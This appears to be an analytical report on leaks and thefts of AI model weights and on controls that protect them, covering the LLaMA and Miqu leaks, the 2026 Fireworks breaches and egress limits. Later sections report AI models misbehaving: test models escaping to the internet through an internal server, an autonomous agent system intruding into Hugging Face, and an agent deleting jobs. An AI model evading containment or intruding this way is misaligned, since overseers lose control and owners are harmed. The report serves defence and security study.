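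The NovelAI leak seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The model's owner has confirmed that strangers were distributing it, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the leak to hackers. The report's finding may have been meant to cover only leading general-purpose models, whereas NovelAI's was a specialised version of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download. RAND also leaves NovelAI out of its count of leaks, but it counts only models that were among the most capable of their time.

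Even this small model had measurable effects, which Zhang and colleagues studied in China. China had no image generator of its own at the time, and policy, language and payment restrictions kept people from using foreign ones. The leaked model came with tutorials, and people could run it for free on their own computers.

Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 records, covering January 2022 to February 2023, from a Chinese platform where customers commission art. Because NovelAI's model drew only anime-style images, they compared the market for paintings of anime characters with the market for wallpapers, which the leak should not have affected. The two markets had moved in parallel before the leak. They estimate that afterwards, relative to wallpapers, the average price of anime paintings fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

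These numbers are consistent if they are differences in logarithms, which add (−64 + 121 = 57). They are inconsistent as ordinary percentages, because 36% of the old price times 221% of the old orders gives only 80% of the old revenue. On the logarithmic reading, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, and artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it.

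NovelAI itself later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. The download has only two components, because users can take the rest from the original Stable Diffusion. Depending on their software, users also have to change the "CLIP skip" setting, which sets which layer of the text encoder (the part that turns a prompt into numbers) the model uses. The stolen training code probably revealed this setting, but NovelAI had explained the underlying method in a public technical post in October 2022.

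### Leaks by trusted recipients: LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Members of the AI community could apply for the files, but Meta did not offer LLaMA as a public chatbot. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted a peer-to-peer download link on the message board 4chan on 3 March, a week after applications opened. *Runaway LLaMA* says the link gave access to the entire package.

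At 16 bits per weight, the four models take up about 236 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in just over five hours. By 4 March, one user had the smallest model running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and takedown requests followed.

Takedown requests can slow the spread of a model but not reverse it. Removing a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier for casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Determined people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere.

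The files were also available outside the 4chan torrent. A GitHub user called shawwn, who had the models, told The Verge, "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually." Either shawwn had an approved download link or someone had shared one. A shared link would be the same kind of weakness that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's private data. Developers can reduce this risk by tying each link to one recipient's account.

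Better links would not have stopped an approved recipient from reposting the files, and this risk grows with the number of recipients. If each one independently has a small chance *p* of leaking the model, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with a thousand. A developer that sends weights to a large research community should therefore expect them to become public. Meta still published the weights of later Llama versions after the leak.

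Miqu, a model that Mistral had given to only a few selected customers, appeared on 4chan in January 2024. Some users suspected that Mistral had posted it on purpose, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reports.

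Mensch called Miqu an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with customers quickly. But The Decoder reported that in users' first tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, on most measures, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. These informal tests suggest that a model its developer considers outdated can still be better than what the public already has.

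The leaked copy of Miqu was quantized, which made it easier to share. The model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight but only 35 GB at 4 bits, a common quantization level.

Mistral had also watermarked the copy. A different mark in each customer's copy would show whose had leaked, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral found the source this way. Watermarks also do little to deter people who do not care about being identified. A developer can avoid such leaks by letting early customers query a hosted model instead of sending them the files.

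### Early appearances: Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss

Llama 3.1 405B reportedly appeared online on 22 July 2024, one day before Meta published it. *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, from the newsletter GenAI360, reported that someone had "allegedly" leaked it on Hugging Face and 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* puts the download at about 763.84 GB and says that a Hugging Face repository appeared and then vanished, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time.

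These sources are weak, but the reported size of 763.84 GB supports them. The 16-bit weights should take up 810 GB. Many programs count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion, which would make the reported size about 820 billion bytes, only 1% more than expected. An 8-bit version would be half as large, so the files were probably a complete set of 16-bit weights. After Meta released the model, anyone with the early files could have checked them against the official ones.

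Getting a copy early was of little benefit, because the download takes 18 hours at 100 megabits per second and many people would barely have finished before Meta released the same model, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), on 23 July. Meta asked downloaders to accept a licence and share their contact details, but people with the leaked files could avoid both.

News coverage that week also used the word "leak" for benchmark results from the same model (Dataconomy, 2024). These results show how capable the model is, but nobody can use them to run it.

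The gpt-oss case also mainly involved information about the models rather than their weight files. *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that deleted repositories and configuration files pointed to a coming family of open models from OpenAI. They suggested up to 120 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design with 128 experts (groups of weights). Configuration files can reveal a model's architecture, but they do not contain its weights.

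A Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, was headlined "OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face". The first replies disputed the wording, and one suggested "Accidentally reveals" instead. Another participant wrote that "we still know next to nothing" about the model. Someone else thought that the smaller version, with about 20 billion parameters, used all its weights for every token, and a later comment corrected this. Anyone with the weights could have checked these details, so the commenters who were guessing probably did not have them. Somebody may have copied the weights before the repositories disappeared, but the discussion is not evidence that anyone did.

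OpenAI released both models on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The release included the weights and the software for running them (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Someone who had copied the weights on 1 August would have had them four days before the public.

Both early appearances may have come from mistakes in preparing a release on a public platform. Developers can reduce this risk by making new repositories private by default and letting only a few accounts make them public.

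### Which of the models came from H100s

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 H100s, according to its announcement, reposted on a forum as *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on H100s. Meta trained the original LLaMA on the A100, the H100's predecessor.

The developers of the other two models have not disclosed which chips they trained them on. In its 2022 post on its methods, NovelAI mentions only "multiple GPUs". *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports that NovelAI used 256 H100s for a later model, but that is not the one hackers took. Mensch named no chip when he confirmed the Miqu leak.

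The date of a leak does not show whether a model was trained on H100s, because developers kept using older chips after the H100 came out and a model can leak long after it was trained. Miqu appeared online in January 2024, but Mistral had trained it earlier. Mistral started from Llama 2, which Meta had trained separately, so Miqu's weights come from two training runs that may have used different hardware.

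For models known to have been trained on H100s, the public record contains one apparent leak of full weights and one early look at a model's design, with no sign of widespread theft from storage. Reports from 2026 have not clearly changed this. OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and customer data among the material a hacker exposed from the music-generator company Suno. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports a theft of datasets and "other AI-related data" but does not link it to any training hardware.

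The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. All five known cases came to light because someone put files or information where strangers could see them. A competitor or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, and the developer might never notice the copying. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent people who wanted to share a model rather than use it in secret.

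### Why the training chip matters little to a thief

A weight file does not tie the model to the chips it was trained on. A thief can copy the file whichever chips were used, and can run the model on any hardware with enough memory and suitable software.

The LLaMA leak shows that running a leaked model doesn't require the hardware used to train it. Meta trained the models in a data centre, but the smallest one needs only 14 GB for its 16-bit weights, plus some working memory. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model can run on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one suits computers with 16 GB. Neither model requires an H100. People in the Hacker News discussion described running other open models on Apple laptops, although one, with 128 GB of memory, called this "a curiosity at best" because the models performed so much worse than the best hosted ones.

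Hardware can still make a stolen model slower or harder to use, but this does not protect the stored file from theft. Some chips lack circuits for the compact number formats developers use to store newer models. Software can convert the numbers to another format, but the model may then need more memory or run more slowly. A program written for Nvidia's chips may also need changes before it works on another manufacturer's.

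The training chip is more useful for estimating how much money a thief has saved. At the median H100 rental price, training Llama 3.1 405B would cost an estimated $105 million. NovelAI's later V3 model took roughly 75,000 H100-hours, or about 12 days on its 256 chips, which would cost about $254,000 at the same price. Llama cost about 400 times as much to train on the same kind of chip, so the chip's name alone is a poor guide to a model's value.

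NovelAI started V3 from the weights of SDXL, a public image model, so the $254,000 covers only the additional training. A thief who stole V3 would not have saved the cost of training SDXL, because anyone could download it for free. Miqu and the image model that hackers took in 2022 were also built on public models, so stealing them would have saved only the cost of the additional training. Without the chip-hours for that training, this method can't estimate the cost for either model.

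## What was taken in the 2026 breaches of AI companies?

In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, acknowledged that intruders had reached some of its customers' model weights. It called those weights "incomplete", but news reports do not explain what it meant by that. Other AI companies lost data, credentials or source code that year, or had someone misuse or replace a model they hosted, but none of those incidents was shown to be a theft of weights.

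### The two intrusions at Fireworks

Greig reports that Fireworks, founded in 2022, has more than 10,000 customers. It mainly sells access to open-weight models. It also trains models for customers, so it stores their datasets, their tuned models and the credentials their jobs use to reach other services.

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which summarises the company's bulletins. The intruder used the credentials to read environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts, in a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs. Some customers had stored secret keys and tokens in these variables. Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials.

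The other intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruder went through the provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there. A person familiar with the matter said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal.

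Statements by Fireworks and its customers give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its internal credentials and begins to contain it |
| 7 October | An intruder uses a supplier's credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin; the supplier warns Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23 October | The cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident |
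| 24 October | The intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through the provider |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace delivers an altered software extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of its data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the data may include customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks discloses the October 24 intrusion and the wider losses |
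| 10 November | Uber files breach notices with US state authorities |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account of the attack |

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests and answers that pass through a running model). A month later, after an investigation by Unit 42, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached account and billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, also secrets, datasets and incomplete weights. The first statement may have been accurate when Fireworks made it, since an early finding of "no evidence" mostly reflects how far an investigation has got.

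杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the exposed billing records included addresses, invoices and account balances, but that Fireworks does not store card numbers. The intruder also accessed the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources on the platform. This information could help a thief choose which files to take.

Fireworks also said it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked. Its inference service does not retain them by default, which reduces what an intruder can find, but the company still holds the datasets and weights that customers have asked it to store.

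### Which intrusion reached the weights?

Reports differ on this point. Claims Journal attributes the loss of "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" to the intrusion that Fireworks discovered on 6 October. David describes the losses in the same order, then says the 24 October intrusion led to further exposure of customer data.

Greig mentions secrets and billing information in connection with the first intrusion, and lists datasets and other AI-related data only after describing the second. 杨 gives one list for both intrusions.

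The weights were more likely taken in the October 6 intrusion, because the only report that explicitly links them to either intrusion, Bloomberg's, links them to that one. That doesn't rule out a further loss of weights on October 24. Fireworks said that intrusion caused "additional customer data impact", which could include weights, and development machines are likely to hold temporary copies of models.

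If the intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to read the weights, giving those credentials narrower permissions and cancelling them sooner would have limited the loss. If the weights were on an outside provider's development machines, keeping customers' weights off those machines would have helped more.

### What "incomplete" could mean

The word could describe the files or the training.

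If the files were incomplete, the intruder reached only some pieces of a model, which are normally of little use by themselves. But many Fireworks customers use open-weight models. If one of them had tuned such a model, a thief might be able to fill the gaps with the matching pieces of the public original. The result would probably keep only some of the customer's tuning.

If training was incomplete, the intruder may have accessed a full checkpoint from a job still running. A checkpoint saved late in a tuning run might perform almost as well as the finished model.

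Fireworks runs training jobs, so it would have had checkpoints of this kind. 杨 translates the word as "unfinished", which favours this reading, but a translator had to choose between the two meanings. The same report refers to "fragments" of datasets where the English reports say only "datasets", which suggests partial files. The evidence does not settle which reading is correct.

An adapter would also be incomplete in a sense, because it works only with its base model. No report says the files were adapters.

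Several other facts are missing:

- **The owners.** Reports name Notion, Cursor and Uber as affected by breaches linked to Fireworks, but do not say that any of them lost weights.
- **The models.** Their names, sizes and abilities are not public, so nobody outside can estimate what the files are worth.
- **Copying.** Fireworks said that the breach "impacted" the models. That could mean that the intruder downloaded them or only had access to them.
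- **Publication.** The reports do not mention the files appearing online or for sale.

The breach is therefore good evidence that criminals can reach private weights at a company that hosts them, but not yet that they took a working model. The models were probably also less valuable than those that leading developers keep private, because Fireworks' main business is serving models that anyone can download.

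### What the intruders were after

Fireworks links the October 6 intrusion to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Its description of the second intrusion refers to "the unauthorized third party," which suggests the same group was responsible, but Claims Journal reports that the company gave no information about who carried it out.

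The owner of the stolen credential pays the bill. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company, Mandiant, described the practice in early November. Greig reports that they had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations' total losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some groups specialise in breaking in, then pass the access to others, who resell it.

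For this business, stolen credentials have an advantage over stolen weights because the victim supplies the computing power. Someone with a copy of the weights has to pay for the chips to run it. A machine with eight H100s costs about $650 a day at the median rental price, so $100,000 would pay for about 150 of them for a day.

The motive is a reason to doubt that weights were the main target, but intruders may also take other valuable files they find. A group that already sells access to models would probably know buyers for a private model.

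Alerts on sudden increases in use and low spending limits on credentials would reduce the profit from LLMjacking. Neither would stop an intruder from downloading weights, because downloads are not billed as model use.

### What Fireworks changed

After the intrusions, Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary permissions, and prevented the intruder from creating new credentials. According to 杨, it also restricted the paths between its networks, tightened access to its storage and analysis systems, and improved its logs. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

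Fireworks made two changes that directly affect stored models and data. It temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets for training and for large batches of requests. It also moved some training jobs to a separate environment with extra network and storage protection.

Fireworks said it detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. The company was still investigating on 9 November and warned that it might find further effects.

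### How a key held by Fireworks led into Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used Fireworks to train and run models. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company traces an attack on its own systems to a key it had issued to Fireworks. The attack went through four stages:

1. An attacker obtained the key, which Fireworks had exposed.
2. The key gave read-only access to a storage bucket that Cursor shared with Fireworks. The bucket held traces, which are records of the work of Cursor's coding agents.
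3. Some traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter some of Cursor's internal services.
4. Data from those services included another credential. With it, the attacker placed altered software on the servers that deliver extensions to Cursor's users.

The altered software was a copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It had the genuine extension's identifier and tried to install a backdoor for remote login to the user's computer. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the copy was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October.

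Cursor said that at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions. The number of compromised computers is probably lower, because the malicious code contained errors and usually lacked the administrator rights it needed. The attack did not compromise Anthropic's own extension. Uninstalling the altered copy does not remove the hidden login.

The traces were mostly from 2025, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), so credentials that still worked in October 2026 had probably been valid for many months. Cursor said that fewer than 0.05% of its users had traces exposed and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials compromised. The damage was still serious because the attacker needed only a few working credentials to go further.

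The accounts of the attack do not say that the bucket held model weights, but the same route would work for stealing weights. A company that has a supplier train its models may give the supplier a key to a bucket of checkpoints.

A control could also have stopped the attack at each stage. If Cursor had accepted the key only from Fireworks' network, the attacker could not have used it from elsewhere. Removing credentials from the traces before sharing them would have kept the attacker from getting any further through the bucket, and short-lived credentials would have expired long before the attacker found them. David recommends limiting the permissions and network location of every key given to a supplier, and practising how to cut a supplier off quickly.

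Cursor acknowledged its part, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It has since moved its inference away from Fireworks, cancelled the key, replaced exposed credentials and rebuilt the marketplace.

### Uber and Notion

Uber lost data through a cloud environment it had built for a supplier, which David identifies as Fireworks. An intruder logged in with the supplier's valid credentials and read drivers' licence data on 7 October without triggering Uber's alerts. Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials the day before, but Uber did not hear about it until 9 October. If the environment had held model weights, two days would have been more than enough time to copy them.

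Alerts are often set to detect failed logins or unknown accounts, and an attacker using a valid credential causes neither. A better sign would be unusually heavy reading by a known account, or a request from an unfamiliar network.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how customers used its AI features. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes a breach that proved more serious than first reported. On 2 November, Fireworks reported access to a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks the next morning, and a day later it deleted everything it had stored there.

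On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved after all. It gave Notion the affected dataset on 8 November, four days after Notion had deleted its data, so a copy must have survived. Investigators may have kept it.

The dataset contained customers' conversations with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and most conversations had no label tying them to a person or a workspace. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a conversation. In mid-November, Notion reported that the breach had exposed keys for other companies' services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*).

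Cursor, Uber and Notion each trace their losses to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The keys used against Cursor and Uber could plausibly have come from the environment variables that the intruder read in early October, but the companies have not confirmed this either.

### Mythos Preview, Mistral and Hugging Face

Three other incidents in 2026 are easy to mistake for thefts of weights. In April, people used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability, so the unauthorised use was serious. But using a hosted model does not give the user its weights, and Anthropic could end the access.

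Mistral had source code stolen in May, and the code was offered for sale again in September. A company cannot undo such a theft, because each sale can give the code to someone new, and any credential in it remains useful until the company cancels it. The theft was not shown to include model weights, whereas the Miqu leak of 2024 put a Mistral model's weights online.

In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent system accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data when it published the notice on 16 July.

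### Replacing a model instead of copying it

In November, someone replaced a model that the AI company Prime Intellect was serving. The original weights were not shown to have been stolen. An attacker can replace a model without having permission to read it, by changing the stored files or the setting that determines which files the serving machines load.

Replacing a model can do harm even when its original weights are public. Users keep sending questions to the same address and may not notice that a different model is answering. The new model could give worse answers or insert flaws into the code it writes for them.

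Fingerprint checks and tight limits on who can change a model in service help against this attack. Limits on outgoing data offer no protection, because the attacker sends a file in rather than taking one out. Encrypting the stored files helps little if the attacker's credential lets them save a new file in the approved way.

Keeping old versions of model files lets the owner quickly restore a model that someone has replaced, but it also gives a thief more copies to steal. Old versions therefore need the same restrictions as the current one.

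An attacker can sometimes use read access to gain write access, or the reverse. At Cursor, the attacker started with a read-only key and found credentials that eventually allowed changes to the extension servers. In Hadad's experiment on Vertex AI, replacing one model file made it possible to read other models. A company that discovers a replaced model therefore also has to check what the replacement could read while it ran.

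## What protects stored weights?

To steal a stored checkpoint, a thief needs a copy they can reach, a credential that the store accepts, permission to decrypt the file and a network connection that can carry it. An owner can restrict each of these and also require a second person to approve access. All of these controls slow down the researchers who use the files every day, and all can fail in known ways.

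### Fewer copies

A company can gather its weights in one place, but RAND described research know-how in 2026 as far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

Deleting old copies of weights helps little if new ones keep appearing. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its protected area. This should also stop a thief inside that area from copying a checkpoint to their own account at the same cloud provider.

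Researchers lose some speed and convenience when weights have to stay in a central store. Checkpoints load more slowly from there than from a machine's own drive, and a team can't use idle machines elsewhere because it can't move the files to them.

Selling access to a model creates more copies of its weights, because they have to be wherever the model runs. In February, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and it had versions for national security customers on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's description of its safeguards for models that might help people make weapons, requires cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval of access. By August 2026, Anthropic expected its defences to come under more strain as it added machines at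 providers with uneven security, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

### Credentials that expire and work only from approved places

Anthropic makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen login works. It also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. The stated goal is "to render stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own infrastructure". Staff log in with physical security keys that respond only to the real site, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could use.

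These rules annoy staff who travel or whose work takes longer than an hour. Training jobs can't rely on manual logins. A job that ran for 54 days would need about 1,300 hourly credentials, so a program has to renew them.

Short-lived credentials and network restrictions don't stop an intruder who controls the training machine, because that intruder receives every new credential and sends requests from an approved network. Exceptions also weaken these protections. An old system that can't handle short-lived credentials, for example, may keep a permanent one. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

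Key expiry matters most while nobody has noticed the theft. Before the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not get the model's weights.

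### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights.

The benefit against insiders depends on how many people have access. Suppose each of 50 people has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights:

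chance that at least one is willing = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

chance that at least two are willing = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ = 9%

The second figure falls to 1.7% with 20 people instead of 50. The real risk is lower if the two willing people don't know about each other, and higher if a recruiter approaches several colleagues or if honest colleagues approve requests without reading them.

When access to the files requires a colleague's approval, the most common failure is probably that the colleague approves requests out of habit. Someone who gets 30 routine requests a day will soon stop asking questions, so the rule works best when few people need the files. It also causes delays, especially at night, when a failed job may have to wait for someone to wake up.

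The second person can't approve every checkpoint read by an automated job. They have to review the job's code instead, because anyone who can change the code can use the job's permissions. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, along with a cryptographic signature that shows who made each change. It uses its model Claude to help review routine changes.

Even with these measures, Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop what it calls sophisticated insiders. The term covers employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

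### Keys held apart from the files

Encryption stops a thief who has stolen a backup credential only if that credential can't also use the decryption key. The owner therefore assigns the key service and the stored files to different administrators.

The key service can keep its main key inside special hardware that performs the decryption without revealing the key. A thief then has to send all decryption requests to the service, where the owner can count, log and refuse them.

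Storing keys separately from the encrypted weights adds a point of failure for the owner. If the key service goes down, jobs can't load their checkpoints, and 16,000 idle H100s cost about $54,000 an hour at the median rental price. If the owner loses the key, the checkpoint can't be recovered. Owners therefore keep spare keys and emergency accounts, which a thief may target instead.

The separation between access to the files and access to the keys is also lost if one administrator can change permissions on both. Some attacks target keys directly. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising RAND's list of attacks, mentions side channels that an attacker could use to extract a key that gives access to the weights.

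### Limits on sharing and restoring snapshots

The owner can set a company-wide rule that overrides project administrators' settings and keeps a thief from sharing a snapshot with an outside account. The same rule can allow restores only into areas with the same restrictions as the original.

Restoring a snapshot needs as much control as sharing one, because an intruder inside the company's own account can restore it to a machine they control without sharing it.

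A strict rule may stop engineers from quickly restoring data, perhaps in a different region, after a storage system fails. Practising recovery regularly shows which restrictions get in the way before an emergency. Without practice, staff tend to switch the rule off under pressure and may forget to switch it back on.

The rule also covers only snapshots. An intruder who can read the live disk can copy the checkpoint as ordinary files, so the owner still has to restrict where those files can go.

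### Egress limits in practice

In its 2025 description, Anthropic put egress limits first among the new measures and called them more experimental than the others. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for a thief who had compromised much of the company's network. It also found that setting limits immediately helped its staff detect and respond to attacks, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why.

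How low the limit needs to be depends on how quickly the security team reacts:

highest safe rate = file size ÷ (compression × time to respond)

If a thief compresses the 810 GB weights of Llama 3 405B 14-fold and the team needs 24 hours to notice and cut off the thief, all outgoing traffic must be limited to about 5 megabits per second to prevent the theft of a full copy. If the team needs one hour, the limit is about 129 megabits per second, so a faster response allows researchers far more bandwidth for the same protection.

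Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its actual egress limits. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its controls make copying multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the goal it had set in 2025. The August report still included egress limits among its ten controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version. According to ai.rud.is, the report does not identify the six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps.

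OpenAI's framework describes rate-limited access to the parameters of unreleased models, which run in isolated environments with restricted egress by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, went further. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its models without an internet connection, and monitoring automatically stops a job if the model reaches the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

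OpenAI introduced some of these measures to contain its own models. In July 2026, models under test got out through an internal server that was allowed to reach the internet to download software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models made this server send requests on their behalf. A human intruder could try the same thing, so a limit has to cover every machine that can pass traffic to the outside, including trusted ones.

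After the incident, OpenAI tightened access to weights, added barriers between risky jobs and other networks, and began continuously testing those barriers with its own models. It also paused some training. The company said the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", referring to the whole response and not just the network controls.

The same controls matter if an AI model tries to steal the weights. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists weight security among the measures that should block harmful actions by its own models.

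Legitimate transfers complicate egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a protected area. A developer that sends a new model to Amazon or Google has to move the full weights out faster than the limit normally allows. If the exception for these transfers stays open, or if a thief can request one, the limit offers little protection. Anthropic has said that it may eventually need to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and sees egress limits as preparation for that.

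### Logs that an intruder cannot erase

An intruder with an administrator's permissions can delete the records of what they read. To prevent this, the owner immediately sends each record to a separate account that the model store's administrators can't control. Storage in that account accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. Each record can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that a record changed later no longer matches the fingerprint in the next.

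Access logs help the security team notice a download, work out which files the intruder read and identify the credentials to cancel, but they don't stop the download. Companies without them may have to assume that the intruder took every file within reach, or may wrongly conclude that nothing was taken.

Logs can't help explain an event that the system never recorded. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is reports that staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes it was an accident but has no record to confirm that.

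A single setting can also disable both a control and its records. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned the classifiers off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An owner could make the same mistakes with a checkpoint store, though neither case involved stolen weights.

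Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. An OpenAI team saw models getting disallowed internet access in late May 2026, but the managers who handled a related incident in July had not learned how significant this was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about a model's behaviour was a false alarm. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy an 810 GB checkpoint in 11 minutes, so an alert with that deadline would protect it only if an egress limit slowed the copying.

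Decoys can give a clearer warning than traffic statistics. Anthropic uses honeypots, which are fake targets for intruders. A decoy checkpoint has no legitimate readers, so any attempt to open it should be reported to the security team. But a careful intruder who knows the real file names will avoid it.

### A stolen key and a backup checkpoint

Suppose a thief finds a backup program's service-account key in old code. The backup is a 5.7 TB checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3 405B. The store accepts requests from the internet, and the thief has a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

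| Controls | What happens | What the thief has after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption; the backup account may use the key | The store accepts the credential, decrypts the checkpoint and sends it | 450 GB |
| Decryption key held separately; the backup account may not use it | The key service refuses to decrypt the file | Nothing readable |
| Separate key and two-person approval; the thief has also stolen a restore account that may use the key | The request waits for a second engineer | Nothing readable, unless the engineer approves |
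| All of these, plus a 10-megabit egress limit; the engineer approves by mistake | The restore starts, but the data leaves slowly | 4.5 GB |

With ordinary encryption, the thief can download the whole checkpoint in 12.6 hours, or just the 16-bit weights in 1.8 hours if they are in separate files.

If the backup account has no access to the decryption keys, a thief who takes it over can't use it to read the weights and has to find a more powerful credential. A second engineer must also approve any request to restore the checkpoint, and can ask why it is needed and call the supposed requester to check. If the engineer approves the thief's request anyway, the permission expires after an hour, in which the thief can copy less than 0.1% of the checkpoint.

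At that rate, the thief would need 180 approvals to take the 16-bit weights, or about 13 if they could first compress the weights 14-fold on the owner's machines. Somebody would probably become suspicious before the thirteenth request. But a long download may continue after the hour is over if the store checks permission only when a download starts. And the egress limit may never apply if the thief can restore the backup to another account at the same cloud provider.

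### How confidential computing releases a key

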